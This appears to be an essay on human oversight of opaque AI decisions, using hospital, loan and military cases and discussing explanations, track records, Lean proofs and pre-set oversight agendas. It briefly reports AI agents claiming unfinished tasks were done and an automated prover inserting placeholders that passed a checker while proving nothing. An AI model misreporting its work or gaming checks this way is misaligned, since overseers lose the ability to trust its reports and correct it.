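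The other case is from war. In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six anonymous intelligence officers, reported that the army had used an AI system called Lavender in Gaza to mark thousands of men as suspected militants. According to the report, officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was male, although they knew the system was wrong about one time in ten. The army denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

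If the officers' account is correct, their check could catch only one kind of mistake. Confirming that a target is a man doesn't show whether he is a militant, much as confirming that a patient has no allergy doesn't show whether B is the cure. The approvers may have paid full attention for all 20 seconds. This is closer to the hospital case than anything at Cigna was, though a slower investigation might have found out who the man was.

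### Tasks that somebody understands

Researchers can count an approver's mistakes only if they know which approvals were mistakes. Anthropic knew which command was dangerous, Dissanayake and colleagues knew where the defects were, and Palod and colleagues had the answers to the exam. Their experiments therefore resemble version one of the hospital case, except that some of the approvers could have understood the decision but didn't look. The experiments measure how often people miss errors that a better-informed or more careful person would catch, so we can't learn from them how people behave when no such person exists.

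A physician who knows that nobody can follow the AI's grounds might be more careful or less careful than a programmer who believes he could read the command if he bothered. She might ask for the AI's record or prescribe the safe drug more often, or she might decide that looking is pointless and sign faster. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants started to look properly when something visibly failed, but in version three a failure would become visible only after the patient had swallowed the drug.

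Researchers could test part of this by giving people an AI whose reasons nobody can work out, letting them approve or overrule its predictions, and waiting for the outcomes. They would learn when people overrule such a system and whether overruling it helps. The same method would not work for deciding who gets the last intensive care bed, because no outcome shows which approvals were mistakes.

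## What could take the place of understanding

An approver who doesn't understand a decision may still be able to rely on an explanation from the AI, its good track record, a computer-checked proof of its answer, or rules the approver set before the AI started work. These substitutes serve different purposes. One may make it more likely that a patient gets the right drug but leave nobody able to judge whether the risk was worth taking. Another may satisfy a regulator without making anyone properly responsible.

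### Explanations

Defenders of explainable AI argue that an approver can be responsible for a decision only if she can find out why the system recommended it. They start from the epistemic condition, which says that a person is responsible for an act only if she knows what she is doing. The same act can be described in several ways, and a person may know that one description is true without knowing that another is. A loan officer who approves a refusal knows that she is turning the applicant down. If the system recommended the refusal because of his race, she is also discriminating against him, but she has no way of knowing that. An explanation would give her a chance to notice. Even if the system never received the applicant's race, the explanation might show that his postcode and his old school counted heavily against him, and she may know the racial makeup of the area and the school.

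A person deciding on an application needs the system's reasons most when she disagrees with its recommendation. Suppose she has reasonable but not conclusive grounds for approving the application, and the system recommends refusing it. The system may have found a pattern she missed, or it may be biased. Without its reasons, she can only guess which. If she and the system agree, or if her own reasons are conclusive, she doesn't need the recommendation. Defenders of requiring explanations conclude that an unexplained recommendation is either useless to her or leaves her unable to decide responsibly.

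This leaves out what she might know about the system's record. If it was right in nine out of ten past disagreements with loan officers, she has a good reason to follow it without knowing its grounds. (The bank would have to make some of the disputed loans to find this out.) But she couldn't tell from the record whether this refusal was discriminatory, so the argument still holds for that question.

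The explanation also has to take the right form. The system's facts may differ from hers, for example if it has his income as $30,000 and she has seen payslips for $50,000. Or the facts may be the same but count differently, as when the system counts his three changes of job against him and she thinks they show ambition. To settle both kinds of difference, she needs to know which facts the system used, whether each one counted for or against him, and how much. "With fewer changes of job, he would have got the loan" doesn't tell her enough, because the changes may have counted against him directly, or they may have led the system to discount his high salary.

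Another argument for explanations concerns what the bank owes the applicant. The philosophers David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl argue that people who decide about others owe them duties of consideration, which roughly means finding out the facts that matter to each person's case and responding to them properly. A bank that refused applicants by drawing lots would violate this duty even towards those who would never have repaid. On this view, opacity can be a problem even if the refusal was correct, because the loan officer can't tell whether the applicant's circumstances got the weight they deserved. The duty gives the physician less reason to demand an explanation. To consider her patient properly, she mostly has to find out what he wants and which drug is most likely to provide it safely, and she may be able to do both without knowing why the AI chose B.

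### Robbins's catch

In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Robbins (2019) objects to making explicability a general requirement for AI. He thinks the need for an explanation depends on the decision and the harm it could do, not on who or what made it. For example, he would ask his daughter why she hit her brother, but she wouldn't have to justify suddenly starting to dance.

Robbins argues that nobody should use machine learning for decisions that require explanations. Suppose a system's explanation for refusing a loan is that the applicant is short and lives in a mostly black neighbourhood. A loan officer can reject this explanation only if she already knows that these things shouldn't count. But if people already know what should count, the bank could write those considerations into an ordinary program whose rules anyone could read, and it wouldn't need machine learning.

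This is good advice for many loans, but it is weaker as a general argument because recognising a bad reason is much easier than listing all the good ones and weighing them. Twenty yes-or-no facts about an applicant can combine in more than a million ways. A loan officer can know that income and debt matter, and that height doesn't, without knowing what to do about every combination. She could use an explanation to veto some recommendations even though she couldn't have written the program.

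Robbins allows that an explanation can teach people something. If a diagnostic AI relied on a patient's exact eye colour, researchers could test whether that colour is a sign of the disease, and then add it to an ordinary program. This would turn version two of the hospital case into version one. In version three, nobody can extract the AI's grounds, so the researchers have nothing to test.

### Whether people are equally opaque

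Some philosophers think it is a double standard to demand more transparency from AI systems than from people. Peters (2022) describes and rejects their argument in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*. He quotes Zerilli and colleagues, who hold that the processes behind human choices are "far from transparent", because people rely on hunches and then invent reasons. In one experiment that supporters of the argument cite, participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter secretly swapped the photographs and asked them to justify their choice. Most didn't notice, and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

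Zerilli thinks an AI's explanations are good enough if they predict its outputs about as well as people's explanations predict their behaviour, even if the AI's explanations don't describe everything that caused those outputs.

Peters replies that giving a reason often changes how people behave afterwards, because they commit themselves to it and try to think and act in ways that fit. Suppose a loan officer tells an applicant that she refused him because of his debts. Even if she acted on a hunch, she will feel some pressure to treat the next applicant with similar debts the same way. By contrast, an AI system's explanations often come from a separate program that estimates what the system did, and those estimates don't affect what the system does next.

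Peters claims only that this makes some human decisions more transparent and trustworthy, which seems right. But if the loan officer refused the first applicant because of his accent, her later consistency about debts doesn't make her explanation true. The difference may also be temporary, since engineers could build a system whose later decisions have to fit the reasons it has already given.

Even if people and AI systems are equally opaque, we don't have to ask less of AI. We could ask more of people instead, for example by requiring judges like those in Virginia to record their reasons.

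### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An explanation can mislead an approver if it doesn't describe what the system did. A common method called LIME slightly changes the details of a case, records how the system's output changes, and fits a much simpler model to the results. The simpler model may predict the output for similar cases even though the system works differently. Peters quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who points out that a completely faithful explanation would be equal to the original model, so nobody would need the original.

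Language models can describe their reasons in words, but these descriptions may be false too. Baum and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which AI agents reported finishing tasks that were still unfinished. An approver would find it much harder to check a false report about reasons than one about whether a task is finished.

A true explanation could give the loan officer everything she lacks. She could catch mistakes, judge whether the reasons were good, be responsible for accepting them, and give the applicant the account that EU law entitles him to. A false but plausible explanation gives her none of this and doesn't comply with the law, though the bank might never get caught. In version three, no explanation will let anyone follow the AI's reasons. Explanations therefore mostly spread or produce understanding, and they can't replace it where nobody can understand the decision.

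Khalili (2023), in *Against the opacity, and for a qualitative understanding, of artificially intelligent technologies*, argues that opaque systems suit people who don't care about the reasons for decisions that affect their lives, and that such people fail to develop practical wisdom. But he suggests that users may not need to follow a system's computations. He thinks they can understand it well enough if they have a qualitative account of what using it will do to their lives.

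The first part of his argument is too hard on the physician. She may care a great deal why the AI chose B and use it anyway, because her patient will die if she waits for an answer. The second part fits her case, since she and the patient can both use an account of the consequences, such as "B will probably cure you, but it kills about one patient in a hundred." Such an account wouldn't be enough for a job applicant who wants to know whether a system treated him fairly, and Khalili says job applicants need to know the criteria behind the decision.

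### A track record

Telling a patient that B kills one patient in a hundred requires a record of what happened to earlier patients. In *AI and the expert*, Ross (2022) argues that relying on an opaque AI can resemble relying on a human expert. People evacuate their homes when meteorologists forecast a hurricane, and they live near nuclear power plants that engineers call safe. Most of them couldn't follow the experts' reasoning without years of training, but it is reasonable and ethical for them to defer. Ross thinks people value transparency in AI mainly as a sign that they can trust it. If they can show in some other way that it is trustworthy, they may be allowed to use it without understanding it.

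The philosopher Alex John London thinks it can be reasonable to use a well-tested AI without understanding how it works, as doctors do with some drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't sure how lithium steadies people's moods, but they had good evidence that both drugs helped patients.

The worse a death is scored, the longer the record the physician needs. With a death scored at −1000, drug B beats the safe drug only if the AI is right more than 96.4% of the time. Suppose the hospital tests the AI on a series of patients and it makes no mistakes. The table shows how many patients the series must include for an AI at or below the required reliability to have at most a 5% chance of getting every patient right.

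| Score for a death | Reliability needed | Patients in a row without a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | 80% | 14 |
| −1000 | 96.4% | 81 |
| −100,000 | 99.96% | about 7,500 |

A hospital could test the AI on 81 patients in a few months. Testing it on 7,500 might take years, and many patients could die if the AI turned out to be worse than its developers thought. The hospital could reduce the danger by testing the AI on old records, if those records show which drug would have worked.

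### When the record runs out

A good overall record can hide a bad one for some patients. Suppose the AI is right 99.9% of the time for the 95% of patients who are of a common type, and 82% of the time for the 5% who have a rare kidney disease. Its overall success rate is about 99%. But for a patient with the kidney disease and a rash, ordering B has an expected value of −98 on the −1000 scale, compared with 60 for the safe drug.

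The hospital could keep a separate record of how often the AI is right about these patients, but there would soon be too few of them to judge it by. If the AI got the first ten right, that would prove little, because an AI that was wrong a quarter of the time would have about a 6% chance of doing the same. And the hospital may have seen only one patient with both the kidney disease and an unusual blood type.

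Robbins discusses a real example of this problem, an AI that he reports outperformed dermatologists at recognising cancerous moles. He thinks it needn't explain its classifications, partly because a positive result leads only to a biopsy. But he also notes that it performs poorly on people with dark skin. Its record on other patients therefore doesn't justify using it on them. A negative result can also harm a patient, if the AI misses a cancer that a doctor might have caught and treated.

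In the mole example, people can guess that skin colour matters because they know the AI works from photographs. It is much harder to guess what affects a system that nobody understands. Every new patient differs from all earlier ones in some way, such as age, diet, or the machine that analysed his blood. Someone who understood why B works could say which of these differences matter. Without that understanding, the hospital can test the differences it thinks of and hope that the others don't matter.

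The comparison with experts is also weakest here. When a surgeon attempts a new kind of operation, other surgeons who understand the old ones can tell the patient whether it is similar enough for the surgeon's past success to carry over. In version three, no human expert can do this for the AI. The comparison with aspirin has a limit too, because an update may change how the AI treats patients, while an aspirin tablet made next year will contain the same drug.

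Within the range the hospital has tested, a track record helps a lot in choosing the right action. It also lets the physician judge for herself whether the risk is morally acceptable, and makes her responsible for knowingly taking it. It may be enough to comply with the EU's oversight rules. It helps much less with decisions about the loan applicant or the patients who need the last intensive-care bed, because no later event shows whether those decisions were fair.

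### Machine-checked proof

Unlike a track record, which gives people reason to trust a system, a formal proof lets them check an answer without trusting the system at all. Mathematicians can write a statement and its proof in a language called Lean, and a small program then checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The check works the same way whether a famous mathematician or an opaque AI wrote the proof, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the idea behind the proof.

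On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by AI. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* reports that many of them come with Lean proofs, and that OpenAI says the results without them could contain errors. For a mathematician who wants to rely on one of these results, a Lean proof is much better evidence than an AI's good record on similar ones, because the check applies to the result itself.

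But the checker confirms only that the formal statement has been proved, and someone still has to know what the statement means. Suppose an AI tries to prove that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but its definition of "prime" mistakenly includes every odd number. The theorem is then trivial, since any even number is 1 plus an odd number. The checker would accept the proof, and a reader who read only the theorem's name would think the AI had solved a famous problem.

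Researchers tried to translate the disproof of Erdős's conjecture into Lean with an automated system. According to Park, nobody had yet written the necessary number theory in Lean, so the system filled the gap with placeholders that passed the checker but proved nothing. Another team completed a translation, but only by assuming two of the deepest results without proof. Anyone who reads their theorem can see those assumptions, but only a trained mathematician can recognise how much of the argument they contain.

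A correct proof of the right statement also doesn't give people any insight into why it is true or why it matters. Zhu and colleagues report that winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, have warned that using mathematical problems to test AI can prioritise producing solutions over understanding them. After the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics called for science "that centers human understanding". For some purposes, the lack of understanding hardly matters. An engineer may need to know only that a formula is correct, while a mathematician deciding what to study next also needs insight into the proof.

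### Whether a moral decision could have a proof

Park proposes that AI systems put the claims that matter most to a serious decision into a form a machine can check. A hospital could do this with part of the case for drug B. A checker could confirm that B has a higher expected value than the safe drug, given a 99% chance that B is the cure and the earlier scores for relief, a cure and a death. Similarly, engineers can sometimes prove that a small network will never recommend more than a certain dose, whatever is in the patient's file.

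Such proofs are useful, but they don't settle the difficult questions, which are about the premises. The 99% has to come from evidence about patients, and a checker can't verify that −1000 is the right value for a death. Park accepts that a valid proof may rest on false premises, the wrong objective, or a badly specified question.

Moral concepts are also harder to define than prime numbers. A bank might prove that changing the race recorded on an application never changes the result, but the system could still discriminate by using the applicant's postcode as a stand-in for race. The bank could also try to prove that it approves equal shares of applicants from each race, but some people would think this unfair if the groups differed in their ability to repay. Because people disagree about what makes a loan decision fair, they would have to argue about the definition before a proof could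 settle the question.

A defender of formal methods could reply that people would need to agree only on a few limits, such as a maximum dose. That is a good reply, and a proof is strongest when it enforces such limits. It can rule out some wrong actions in all three versions of the hospital case. Whoever writes the limit makes a moral judgment about every order it covers, and can be responsible for setting it too high or too low. The proof may also help show that a system tracks the reasons it should, but it can't replace the explanation that the law promises a loan applicant.

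### Rules set in advance

AI agents that carry out long tasks need more guidance than a limit such as a maximum dose. Baum and colleagues argue for anticipatory oversight, meaning that a person should set out the most important considerations before the agent starts work. In their example, an AI secretary handles dozens of letters and meetings an hour for a researcher. There would be little point in having the agent if the researcher had to approve each one, but she might miss what mattered to her if she only looked at overall results now and then.

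Baum and colleagues take the basic idea from the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided the supervision of automated machines into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the results. People are bad at monitoring for long periods, and monitoring gets harder as the machine does more on its own, so more of the supervisor's work has to come before and after the machine acts. Managers already delegate this way, but they can rely on shared training and can ask an employee whether he sees why something matters. Baum and colleagues don't think people can count on this with an AI agent, so supervisors have to write down much that they would leave unsaid to a colleague.

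They call the written document a normative agenda. It has four kinds of content:

- purposes, which say what the agent should pursue and what takes priority
- authorisation boundaries, which say what it may do, and with which tools and data
- considerations, meaning the values and commitments it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case
- escalation triggers, which say when it must hand a decision back to a person

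A hospital could write an agenda for an agent that orders drugs. The agent's purpose would be to cure patients without exposing them to unreasonable risks. The agenda could let it order drug A freely, but order B or C for a rash only if the patient had agreed and the estimated risk of death was below one in 10,000. The agent would also have to give weight to a patient's wish to avoid side effects, and call a physician whenever a patient had kidney disease.

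The physicians wouldn't get all of this right the first time, so Baum and colleagues describe a repeating cycle of specification, running and inspection. A person first writes the agenda, perhaps testing drafts on simulated cases. The agent then acts under it. Afterward, the person compares the agent's actions with the agenda and revises the agenda.

Through inspection, the researcher can discover what she forgot to write down. Suppose her agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to a colleague who has asked about it. There is a good reason to do this once, but if the agent does it half a dozen times, confidential work will circulate much more widely than she wanted. She may realize that she cares more about confidentiality than her university requires, and add a stricter rule. Baum and colleagues don't expect her ever to finish the agenda, because a reason for an act in one case can be a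 reason against it in another.

### How the rules can fail

The cycle can fail at several points, and different people have to answer for different failures:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Who has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda leaves out something that the person's role required | The person who wrote it |
| Translation | The system can't represent the agenda properly, or doesn't take up revisions | The provider |
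| Compliance | The agent doesn't act as the agenda requires | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody compares the agent's actions with the agenda | The person who should have done so, or the provider if the records were unreadable |

This makes it easier to hold people responsible for what they could control. A physician who forgot to include patients with kidney disease is responsible for a different mistake from a company whose agent ignored a rule about them. If everybody did their job properly and a patient died anyway, the person in charge would still have to answer for the death but would not be at fault.

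The agenda can also become a formality. Baum and colleagues warn of "oversight theatre", in which an institution produces agendas and inspection records that satisfy a checklist but change nothing. They admit that their framework makes this easier to detect but doesn't prevent it. The framework also takes a lot of time to follow, and someone who approves commands by reflex may inspect records the same way. In Yan's experiment, the people who wrote standing rules approved most of the requests that those rules sent back to them. Their four short rules were much simpler than a full agenda, so this doesn't show that an agenda would fail. It does suggest that the value of handing a decision to a person depends on how much attention she gives it.

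Rules set in advance do more than the other substitutes to preserve moral judgment when nobody can understand the agent's reasons. The physicians can decide how much risk is acceptable for a rash while they have time to think and talk to patients. But they are judging kinds of cases, so they can't account for features of a particular case that they didn't foresee. Whether the agent does the right thing depends on whether it follows the rules and estimates the risks correctly.

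Baum and colleagues argue that their approach fits the human oversight requirements in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. They leave open whether writing an agenda could count as substantially modifying the system, which would give the institution that wrote it the legal duties of a provider.

### Refusing to use the system

All this works only if people can write the agenda as reasons that allow for exceptions, check the agent's actions against it, and change it quickly when they find a problem. Checking is especially difficult in version three. An inspector can see from the record whether the agent ordered B for a patient with a rash, but not whether it gave proper weight to his wish to avoid side effects, because nobody can follow its grounds. Baum and colleagues say a system that produces a million justifications no human could read fails this requirement, even if every justification is correct.

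They don't think institutions should relax the requirements for systems that fail them. They conclude that if a high-risk agent needs this kind of oversight, institutions should put off using the agent until that oversight is possible. They also think the evidence suggests that today's agents don't meet the requirements.

This conclusion is about high-risk agents, and applying it to every important decision that nobody understands could do great harm. Suppose a fast-moving infection kills 30% of patients who get drug A and 1% of those who get the drug that the AI recommends. If the hospital uses drug A while it waits for a system it can inspect, about 29 more of every hundred patients will die. A family who asks why the hospital didn't use the AI deserves an answer as much as a family whose relative the AI killed, and it would be a poor answer to say that the hospital couldn't have explained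 the AI's choice.

Ross makes a similar point when she says that fairness is only one of the values at stake, and that people should count all the costs of demanding transparency. Opaque AI could be most useful in areas such as health, agriculture and public safety, which are also where people demand the most transparency. Robbins gives the example of software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. He reports that it was 93% accurate, compared with 73% for human operators, and about 30 seconds faster on average. A strict rule against opaque systems would have kept it out of use. (Robbins says the software can't cause harm, but he also mentions the worry that an operator might ignore her own suspicions because it hadn't raised an alarm.)

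A hospital can know what it loses by refusing to use an AI only if it can compare the AI's results with people's. It can do this for infections and cardiac arrests, but not for deciding who gets the last intensive-care bed, because nobody can show that the AI's rankings are fairer than a committee's. If the hospital refuses to use the AI for that decision, it gives up a benefit that nobody has established and keeps a committee that can at least tell a family why another patient came first. The committee may be biased too, but its members can question one another's reasons.

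A bank may also lose little by using a model that people can read. Robbins thinks explainable systems are generally less powerful, so a bank that used one might refuse some people who would have repaid. But according to Peters, Rudin thinks readable models aren't always less accurate than opaque ones. If the bank can find a readable model that predicts repayment about as well, it has little excuse for using an opaque one that might discriminate without anyone noticing.

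The hospital could refuse the AI for only some conditions. For example, it could use the AI for infections and forbid it for rashes, where the safe drug works well enough. For other conditions, it could record the AI's recommendations without acting on them, then compare them with what happened to the patients. Some patients might do worse during the wait than they would have with the AI, but the hospital would be collecting the evidence it needs to decide whether to use it.

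The hospital would also have to make sure it could still refuse later. Park warns that a system may be right often enough to become indispensable before anyone can examine its reasoning. If the hospital stops training physicians to treat infections because the AI does it better, in ten years it may have nobody who can take over when the AI starts making mistakes.
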